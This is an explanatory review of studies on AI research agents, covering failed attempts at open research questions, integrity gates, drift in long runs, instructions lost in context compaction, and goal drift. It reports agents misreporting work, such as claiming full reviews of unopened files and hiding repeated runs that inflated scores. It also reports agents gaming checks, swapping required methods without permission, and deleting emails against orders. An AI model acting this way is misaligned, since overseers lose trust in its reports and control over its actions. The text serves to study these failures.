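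Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well as the AI reviewers. The result doesn't show whether they can recognise good research.

One test cited as supporting evidence that models fail to adapt found that earlier models did not improve at a complicated board game over 30 attempts, even with notes on what they had learned. That evidence is now out of date. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten games.

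Neither agent started over. Both could have given the problem to a subagent whose context did not include the failed attempts, but they rarely used subagents this way. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterward. When its alarms failed, the TabPFN agent changed its goal and wrote a paper arguing that the alarm it had been looking for could not exist. The experiment may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and gave the agent no way to abstain.

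The agents also made poor use of their resources. The personas agent spent just over a third of its model credits and the TabPFN agent about 40%, though both could check their budgets at any time. The personas agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

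Finally, the agents stopped following explicit instructions as the runs went on. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, and NeurIPS would have rejected them for this without review. Each agent had a paid credit for the strongest reviewing tool, but one never used it. Early in the runs, both agents acknowledged the rules on how long to explore, but they later ignored them.

Kirgis and colleagues found no instance of either agent hiding or misrepresenting results in its final paper. Subagents invented or misreported something five times, and the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught the error each time.

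### A second model and some doubts about the test

A poor scaffold can make a good model look bad, so the researchers repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex, both made by OpenAI. This agent had the opposite budget problem and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars of it for writing the paper. Its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. However, it found and used a real dataset of the right kind, registered its hypotheses, and honestly reported a negative result.

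The evidence is still thin because it comes from two questions and five runs, two of which were pilots with the model's reasoning switched off. The original authors had far longer and used much more computing power, but that can't fully explain the failures of agents that left most of their budget unspent. The researchers also could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

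The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own solutions in mind. In a side note to the organisers, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a complaint an outside reviewer could not have made. Some members of the core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is not imminent, and the paper acknowledges that their views could have affected the design and interpretation. One of them, Stephan Rabanser, co-authored the original TabPFN paper. The coauthors disagree about whether the agents' shortcomings came from a lack of creativity, faulty reasoning or a habit of sticking to early beliefs.

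I doubt a different reviewer would find either paper sound, though, because a circular measurement and a universal claim based on a few failed attempts are faults whatever the reviewer's view of the problem.

### Fifteen follow-up papers for working scientists

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested more agents on more questions and replaced the expert reviewer with a checklist. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, resulting in 15 research directions in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. The goal of some is an improvement, such as reconstructing a function from fewer measurements. About half are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its output becomes useless.

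Each scientist also stated what a follow-up would have to achieve. An AI model turned these statements into instructions and checklists, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. The agents saw every condition in advance. They had no time limit and received the original paper with its code and data, internet access, and eight high-end GPUs if the scientist thought they were necessary. Because agents in early trials often stopped before finishing, the researchers relaunched them until the agents judged their own submissions complete, up to a maximum of five rounds.

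Nine agents each wrote one paper per direction, 135 in all, and a run took 14 hours on average. Each paper then had to pass three gates. The integrity gate required it to contain no fabrication or unverifiable claims, so its numbers had to match the logs and its description of the method had to match the code. The completeness gate required every file and record the instructions asked for. The sufficiency gate required the paper to meet the scientist's conditions for success. A paper failed a gate if it failed any item on the checklist.

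No paper passed all three gates, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity.

| Agent | Integrity items met | Other items met | Papers passing integrity gate | Papers meeting 90% of sufficiency items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 2 of 15 |
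| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, passed the completeness gate. It passed the integrity gate too, but not the sufficiency gate.

The all-or-nothing rule is strict. If a checklist had 30 independent items and an agent had an 84% chance of meeting each, it would meet all 30 about once in 200 attempts. Lee and colleagues therefore also report how many papers met at least 90% of the items for a gate. For integrity, this lower threshold raised the count to 13 papers for GPT-6 Astra and to nine each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The other six agents still had none, so every one of their papers missed more than 10% of the integrity items.

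The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which affected 90 papers. Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85 papers, and 68 papers claimed work the agent had not completed. Less often, agents used data they should have set aside for the final test (23 papers), drew misleading comparisons or conclusions (21), or misreported the results of the method they were trying to beat (15). Two papers presented numbers that the agent had typed into the code as if the code had computed them. Many papers had several of these faults.

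Outside the integrity gate, many of the problems involved missing documentation. The judge found inadequate files or records in 128 papers, such as a missing dated plan written before the final experiments. It also found that 120 papers departed from the required method, 104 explained their results inadequately, and 83 missed the scientist's targets. It did not mark down the other 52 papers for missing the targets, although some of their results may not be trustworthy.

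### What the agents did during the runs

Lee and colleagues read the trajectories of 64 submissions for habits that might explain the failures. In 58 submissions, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it recognised that it had not met a requirement and noted the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. In 21, it replaced required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

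In one case of lenient checking, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished. The program took its list of experiments from the launch script, so it reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete even though four planned runs had never started. The agent continued to trust this figure in later reviews. Checking the runs against the original plan instead of the launch script would have revealed the gap.

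GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt to model the forces between atoms shows the second habit, writing up a method despite knowing its shortcomings. The method beat the existing one in one test but lost when the agent fitted it to the full dataset. It also missed the efficiency target and did worse on all three additional materials. The agent acknowledged all this and wrote the paper anyway, although no deadline required it to stop. The paper is much more useful to readers than one that hid the losses, so the habit is less a sign of dishonesty than of giving up early.

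The audit probably leaves out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the two strongest agents on integrity items. Lee and colleagues describe the 64 audited papers as a random sample from 105 submissions "spanning all nine evaluated agents", but the nine agents wrote 135 papers, and at that rate seven agents would have written 105. In parts of their discussion of running time, they also use 105 papers and call GPT-5.6 Sol the only agent to pass the integrity gate, which is true only if Astra and Opus are excluded. The habits may therefore be less common in those two agents than the figures suggest.

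Longer runs did not produce better papers. When Lee and colleagues compared different agents on the same direction, the slower ones tended to meet fewer items. Somers' D, which is 1 if the longer run always scores higher, −1 if it always scores lower and 0 if there is no association, was −0.31 for integrity items and −0.32 for the rest. This mostly reflects which agents were slow. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a median run of 19.5 hours, against 2.9 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. The association was close to zero across one agent's runs on different directions.

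Neither comparison shows what would happen if the same agent spent more time on the same question. An agent may work longest on the hardest directions and score worst on them, which would hide any benefit from the extra hours.

### A judge that graded its own papers

GPT-6 Astra, the top-scoring agent, also applied the checklists as judge. It graded each paper four times, and an item passed only if at least three verdicts were favourable. A bias towards its own work could have inflated its lead over the other agents, but that bias could not explain why every paper failed, since GPT-6 Astra failed its own papers too.

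To check the judge, Lee and colleagues gave the scientists anonymous papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and collected their criticisms. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' assessments of whether a paper had achieved the goal of the follow-up. The checklists covered 94% of the 133 major weaknesses the scientists raised, and the judge agreed with the scientists on 83% of those covered. For 73 criticisms of scientific quality and impact, coverage fell to 75% and agreement to 64%. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method, while the judge rated the same discussion as substantive.

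This check included no papers by GPT-6 Astra, so it could not show whether the judge favours its own work. It also tested whether the judge shared the scientists' complaints, but not whether the judge's own complaints were justified, so it is unclear how many of the 114 integrity failures were false alarms. The judge was fairly consistent, reaching the same integrity verdict all four times on 86.5% of a sample of 52 papers, more often than a second judge did.

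### Two tests by Epoch AI

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, asked agents to invent a method of post-training, the stage that refines a language model after its initial training. People had already found one good answer, a recent method called SDPO in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and the agents' results were judged against it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

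Unlike the other open questions, this one could be scored by measuring how much each new method improved the model. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. After correcting for that and excluding improvements that broke the rules of the task, the researchers credited it with 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying methods the agent already had. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

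Both agents inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Even if ten runs are equally good, the best will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average when scores are normally distributed. The transcripts show that both agents recognised that this would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its own at all. Both agents also described the new methods at length but barely acknowledged the older work behind them.

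Even when agents knew the right idea, they evidently had trouble making it work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out during the project and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting it, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Claude Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the text of the paper.

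In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports on Epoch's other test, which gave six models tasks from Epoch staff's own work. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

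*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in an October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The round's 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 65% or 82% means that a typical piece of work met much of the standard, not that the models succeeded on that share of tasks. A person would still have had to find and supply what was missing.

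### Where the studies agree and where they conflict

In all four studies, agents settled too early. They dropped good ideas after one weak test, wrote up a method despite having evidence that it had missed its targets, or handed in something close to a first attempt. This happened with different models, scaffolds and graders, so a single flaw in study design is unlikely to explain it.

The studies conflict on whether agents report their work honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresentation in Claude Opus 4.8's final papers, but all 15 of the model's papers in *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity gate, nine of them because they claimed work the agent had not completed. The results differ partly because Kirgis and colleagues looked for deliberate misrepresentation meant to make a result more compelling, while Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch between paper, code and logs,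 including careless ones. The TabPFN paper might well have failed Lee and colleagues' test because it described its alarm in two incompatible ways. Kirgis and colleagues had also told the lead agent to double-check its subagents, which may have prevented some errors.

How honestly an agent reports its results probably depends on the task too. GPT-5.6 Sol reported a negative result on the TabPFN question, but in Epoch's test, where it had a score to beat, it did not report the repeated runs that had inflated its result. Two cases are too few to establish that having a score to beat encourages misreporting, but they suggest that an agent's honesty on one kind of task is weak evidence of its honesty on another.

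Who reviews the work, and at what stage, may also make a difference. The reviewer that never accepted a draft from Claude Opus 4.8 was a separate subagent that saw only the finished paper. The lenient checks in *Into the Unknown* came from agents assessing their own work mid-run.

None of the studies measured how people would do under the same conditions. Nobody gave a human researcher six days on the TabPFN question, and Lee and colleagues did not put any human-written follow-up through their gates. It is therefore unclear how often a competent scientist would meet every item. Owen and Bye do compare the agents with people, but only with the researchers who wrote one successful paper. Many researchers who try to invent a training method presumably fail, and their attempts never become benchmarks.

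The studies also tested different generations of models. Of the four, only Hong's November test included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and it mixed research tasks with everyday office work. The studies rarely repeated runs. Each agent in *Into the Unknown* wrote only one paper per direction, so it is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra would pass the integrity gate on the same 11 directions if it tried again.

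## Why do agents drift from the task as a run gets longer?

Kirgis and colleagues saw agents acknowledge their instructions early in a run and ignore them later. Lee and colleagues saw agents replace required work with something easier. Agents drift partly because a longer run has more steps that can go wrong, and partly because of how language models use the text in their context. Experiments have isolated several causes, including cluttered contexts, a model's own earlier mistakes, and summaries that omit instructions. But the evidence that obstacles push agents towards easier methods comes only from logs.

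### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps and the agent must get every one right. If it has a 99% chance of success at each step, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. An agent with a 99.9% chance at each step completes it about 90% of the time. A test of single steps would barely distinguish these two agents, even though the second is more than twice as likely to complete the long task.

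If an agent has the same chance p of succeeding at each step, it completes a task of n steps half the time when p^n = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 / ln p. That is about 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 steps when p is 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains on short tests can hide rapid growth in the length of task a model can complete.

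This explains why long runs fail more often, but a run drifts only if an early error also shapes the later work, as hiding incomes at random did in the statistics office example.

### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's time horizons. Ord measured tasks in minutes of human working time and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute. Such an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If h is its 50% time horizon and t is the length of the task, then

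chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h).

Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. To find the 80% horizon, set the chance of success to 0.8 and solve for t/h:

t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

As a rough check, if three stretches of work each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8³, or about 51%. By the same method, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

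METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the data. But the other models had low ratios too. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, or ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. In METR's newer data, the curves from Zhao's reanalysis, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), still give a ratio of 0.25 or less for nine of the ten strongest models.

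### Does the failure rate really fall during a task?

A low ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon could mean that agents become less likely to fail once they are past the early part of a task. Gus Hamilton tested this by adding a parameter, k, to Ord's formula. The failure rate rises during a task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly about 0.6, which implies a ratio of roughly 0.15. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), to drop the assumption of a constant failure rate.

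However, METR's data come from different tasks of different lengths, and some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose that, at every length, half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. The failure rate stays constant within each task, yet the average success rate falls to 80% at about 7 minutes and 50% at about 34 minutes, a ratio of 0.2. By 34 minutes the agent already fails about nine in ten of the hard tasks, so lengthening the tasks further adds few failures, and the average declines slowly.

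Zhao proves that whenever the ratio is 0.25 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates could have produced METR's fitted curve exactly, a possibility Ord had mentioned in a 2025 footnote. Tasks with rising failure rates could have produced it too, so the curve cannot show that agents become more reliable as they work.

Repeated runs of the same task provide more information, because an agent tends to succeed at an easy task every time. When Zhao added them to the analysis, none of the main results showed a falling failure rate, and the results for the five strongest models in METR's older data pointed to a rising one. This conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao's experiments, described below, give reason to doubt that assumption.

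### When agents can repair their mistakes

The calculations so far assume that one mistake ruins the task, but agents can often notice and fix their mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong and fixes nine out of ten of those errors. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it fixes half its errors, the chance is about 61%.

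Ord took the good fit of the constant-rate model as indirect evidence that agents in early 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes. But when METR's researchers read a sample of failed runs for their original study, they found that newer models were much better than older ones at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating unsuccessful actions. Agents still struggled when a task gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out relevant information themselves.

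People may be better at recovering. Hamilton's estimate of k for the people METR timed was about 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly on very long tasks than it would for an agent with the same 50% horizon. But these results combine people of different ability, which could produce a slow decline just as mixing easy and hard tasks can.

In research, an agent's ability to repair mistakes helps most when those mistakes cause a visible failure, so an agent could become very good at debugging and still let unnoticed mistakes build up.

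### The same steps are harder in a longer task

Zhao checked whether the early steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. The task was to start with a number, multiply it by the first number in one list, add the first number in another list, and continue down both lists. Zhao wrote each problem in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

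The same effect appeared in three more experiments, including one on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, the effect came mainly from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. The lists accounted for about half the effect in gpt-oss-20b, and most of the rest appeared when Zhao asked for more steps without changing the lists. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task.

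These were arithmetic puzzles without tools, so the size of the effect may be quite different in research agents. The experiments do show that the surrounding context can make a model fail at a step it can usually do, a possibility that Ord's model leaves out.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which models performed worse as their input grew, even when the extra text was blank space. It then tests which abilities suffer by having Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, keep a ledger for 400 steps. At each step, the model has to number a new record, add two figures, and flag the record if its code has appeared before.

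With nothing else in the context, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, and its sums stayed about equally accurate throughout. But it increasingly flagged new codes as old ones, doing so for 1 of 3,860 new records in the first half of the runs and 39 of 3,740 in the second. It also missed a quarter of the codes that had last appeared 150 steps earlier, though it was no worse than before at recognising recent ones.

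Serval next inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record. The numbering went wrong in all 20 runs, while any effect on the sums was too small to detect. An agent's code might therefore look as good as ever late in a run even though the agent has lost track of which experiments it has done.

### How earlier mistakes lead to new ones

An agent's context also contains its own earlier work, including its mistakes. To test how this affects later work, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a list of common words, each with a number. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs, and accuracy on individual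 turns fell as the runs went on.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced each model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect, so the length of the context did them little harm. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it arises because language models learn to predict likely text, and the likely continuation of a record full of errors contains more errors.

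Larger models were just as vulnerable to earlier mistakes as smaller ones, but models that reason before they answer were not affected. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models that did not reason, removing the history helped, but telling them to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

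The scores in this study are now out of date. GPT-5 could complete 2,176 steps in a single turn, against 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Because leading agents now generally reason before they act, self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for them than for models that did not reason. But those reasoning models could ignore their earlier answers because the words and numbers were still in the context. An agent on the fifth day of an investigation often has only its own summary of the first day, and would have to reopen files or repeat experiments to check it.

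Serval's ledger shows that a single error can persist. At about step 100, Serval added 10 to the record number in the model's latest answer. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When every later message began with a reminder of the right number, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. The false 12% in the statistics office example could persist similarly, because each later summary would copy it from the one before.

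### Instructions lost in compaction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete but to take no action until told to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent began clearing it out, ignoring several orders to stop. In a post that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Yue says the agent lost the original instruction during compaction. This explanation is plausible, but it is a reading of one log and doesn't prove that compaction caused the deletions.

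In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident. They gave the same kind of instruction to an agent running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the instruction was missing and 8% of those where it remained. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction was evidently a major cause, but an agent can also disobey an instruction that is still in its context.

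A test in *Governance Decay* (2026) separates the effect of losing a rule from the effect of a long context. The model GLM never broke a rule that was visible in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, but never when given the same summary plus the rule. However, 5,900 tokens is very short for a long run, so the test doesn't rule out additional harm from much longer contexts.

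How often real summaries lose instructions depends on the model and the kind of instruction. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long conversations and agent histories, most of them about 100,000 tokens long. The summaries kept only 17% of the constraints on average, and about 5% for records of long web research. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of what users had asked for. Much of the gap may be because Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models to write the summaries. Their use of artificial constraints is probably not the main reason, because the same models also kept at most 28.6% of constraints taken from real software projects.

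The average of 81% hides a difference between kinds of instruction.

| What the user specified | Share lost at the next compaction |
|---|---|
| Features to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on the information needed to continue. The agent can also recover a forgotten feature from its files, but an instruction about how to work may exist only in the conversation. In the statistics office example, the plan to hide incomes in a realistic pattern is such an instruction. A summary could easily include "compare the two methods" but omit how to make the comparison fair.

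The loss also grows with each compaction. Salle and colleagues ran agents on ProgramBench, in which the agent rebuilds a program without seeing its source code. The prompt contains three rules against cheating, and the model is told to keep such constraints in its summaries. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a rule had disappeared, nothing in the later context restated it. The models differed greatly, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73. However, the lost rules can't explain why agents began to cheat on this benchmark, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

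Benchmark scores barely reflected these losses. When Salle and colleagues triggered compaction at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. But on a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 with later ones. The study covers only a few tasks per benchmark, each run twice. Still, agents that forget how they were supposed to work can evidently score well on benchmarks that measure only their output.

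### Agents that abandon a goal they can still see

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents would stick to a goal that remained in their context. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio, with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. In one version, the agent received news articles and emails from simulated colleagues that pressured it to pursue the other goal, without ever ordering it to switch. In another, the agent had to pursue the other goal for a while and then return to its main one.

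The drift score ranged from 0, meaning the agent invested as it did without pressure, to 1, the worst drift. Agents with a basic prompt and a profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93 under pressure. A more forceful prompt greatly reduced drift. In the second version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing the temporary goal. Agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

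To find out why agents drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the original instructions did not explain it well. They then replaced the agent's earlier responses with random text, and drift increased as the number of these responses grew. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, but the researchers call the evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The test is also indirect, because an agent that copies random text can't trade at all, which counts as drift even if it hasn't adopted another goal.

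The models in that study are now obsolete. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer ones, all of which kept to the profit goal for 30 steps under pressure, apart from small fluctuations. They did worse when continuing a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched on usually recognised the right goal but often failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version of the test with a long temporary phase.

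Some of this apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered consistently only when the prompt stated that the agent should also reinvest the money tied up in existing shares. The results also varied between the stock-trading simulation and one set in a hospital emergency room. Because the newest models in the study date from late 2025, the scores may not apply to current agents. But research agents regularly continue work that another agent began, and testing them under outside pressure is a poor way to predict how they will handle a bad start.

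### Swapping the planned method for an easier one

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe a different kind of drift, in which an agent changes the experiment when it hits an obstacle. They tried to produce four machine-learning papers with as little human help as possible. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro developed the ideas, plans and evaluations, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments.

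| Research idea | Result | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Getting agents to cooperate with no prior practice | Failed while running experiments | Simplified method, outdated defaults |
| Planning ahead in an unpredictable simulated world | Failed at evaluation | Simplified method, poor experimental design |
| Changing how a model learns to predict such a world | Failed at evaluation | Simplified method, outdated defaults |
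| Detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety rules | Accepted by a conference for AI-written papers | Outdated defaults, lost context |

The second attempt is the clearest example. The plan was to combine a model that predicts how its environment will change with a method that searches through future actions. Training hit a time limit with only 1% of the steps complete. The agent then rewrote the program to use a simpler actor-critic method, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. It described the change as more efficient and in line with current research, but the new program no longer tested the original idea.

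According to Trehan and Chopra, the coding agent often treated a long running time as an error to fix. In the third attempt, after one error in rebuilding an existing system, the agent made a series of simplifications instead of looking for the cause. They also describe agents that forgot earlier decisions. The coding agent made up new settings instead of using those in the plan. When it wrote the paper, it relied on recent files and neglected the original idea, so the draft read like a list of experiments.

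The logs show that the agent switched methods after the time-out, but not why. It probably hadn't forgotten the original plan, because it announced the new method as a change of strategy. It may have prioritized getting code to run over answering the question. The plan was also part of the problem, because it was too demanding for the six hours on one GPU that the system allowed. A human researcher would have had to change it too, but preferably to a smaller test of the same idea.

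Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that four ideas are too few to show how common these failures are, and that they did not run controlled comparisons. Their models are also out of date, but Lee and colleagues saw the same behavior in the logs of more recent ones. Neither study gave an agent the same plan with and without the obstacle, so neither shows that the obstacle caused the swap.

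## Why do agents report work they did not do?

When researchers compare agents' reports with their logs, they often find drift that the agents didn't report, which makes it more damaging, and sometimes find claims about work that never happened. The most likely main cause is that training rewards reports that look complete, because graders often can't tell finished work from a convincing description of it. Poor records probably contribute too. It is harder to establish whether agents ever knowingly mislead people, though a few logs contain signs that they do.

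### Reviews of files the agent never opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files, then checked the logs to see which files the agents had opened. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios. In three, the agent examines code to audit a billing service's security, review a company's infrastructure configuration, or decide whether payments software is ready for release. In the other two, it vets 240 mathematical proofs or plans a software team's next round of work from 519 documents. The researchers planted between one and four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off.

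Each collection fit in the context window of every proprietary model in the test, so those agents could have read everything. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in any tool output, including a subagent's.

Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs. An LLM judge decided whether the model had disclosed the gap in each incomplete review.

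| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they misled the reader, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the unopened files, even though the prompt had asked them to explain how they scoped the review. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another, GPT-5.6-terra misled the reader without stating anything false. It wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them.

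Every model misled the reader in more than half of its incomplete reviews, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5 did so by falsely claiming that the review was complete, in 36 of its 100 runs, and never by just leaving a gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 made that false claim in only 8 runs but left the gap unmentioned in 54.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. The obvious reason is that they had not read the relevant lines. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. But the comparison between the two groups pools scenarios of different difficulty, so it doesn't isolate the effect of skipping files. Agents that admitted their review was partial missed the most defects, partly because many of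 them were reviewing proofs, where defects were hardest to spot. They had at least warned their readers that they hadn't checked everything.

Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus. The 80% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of them. That figure excludes milder cases and is a share of all sessions, including those in which the agent finished the job and had nothing to disclose.

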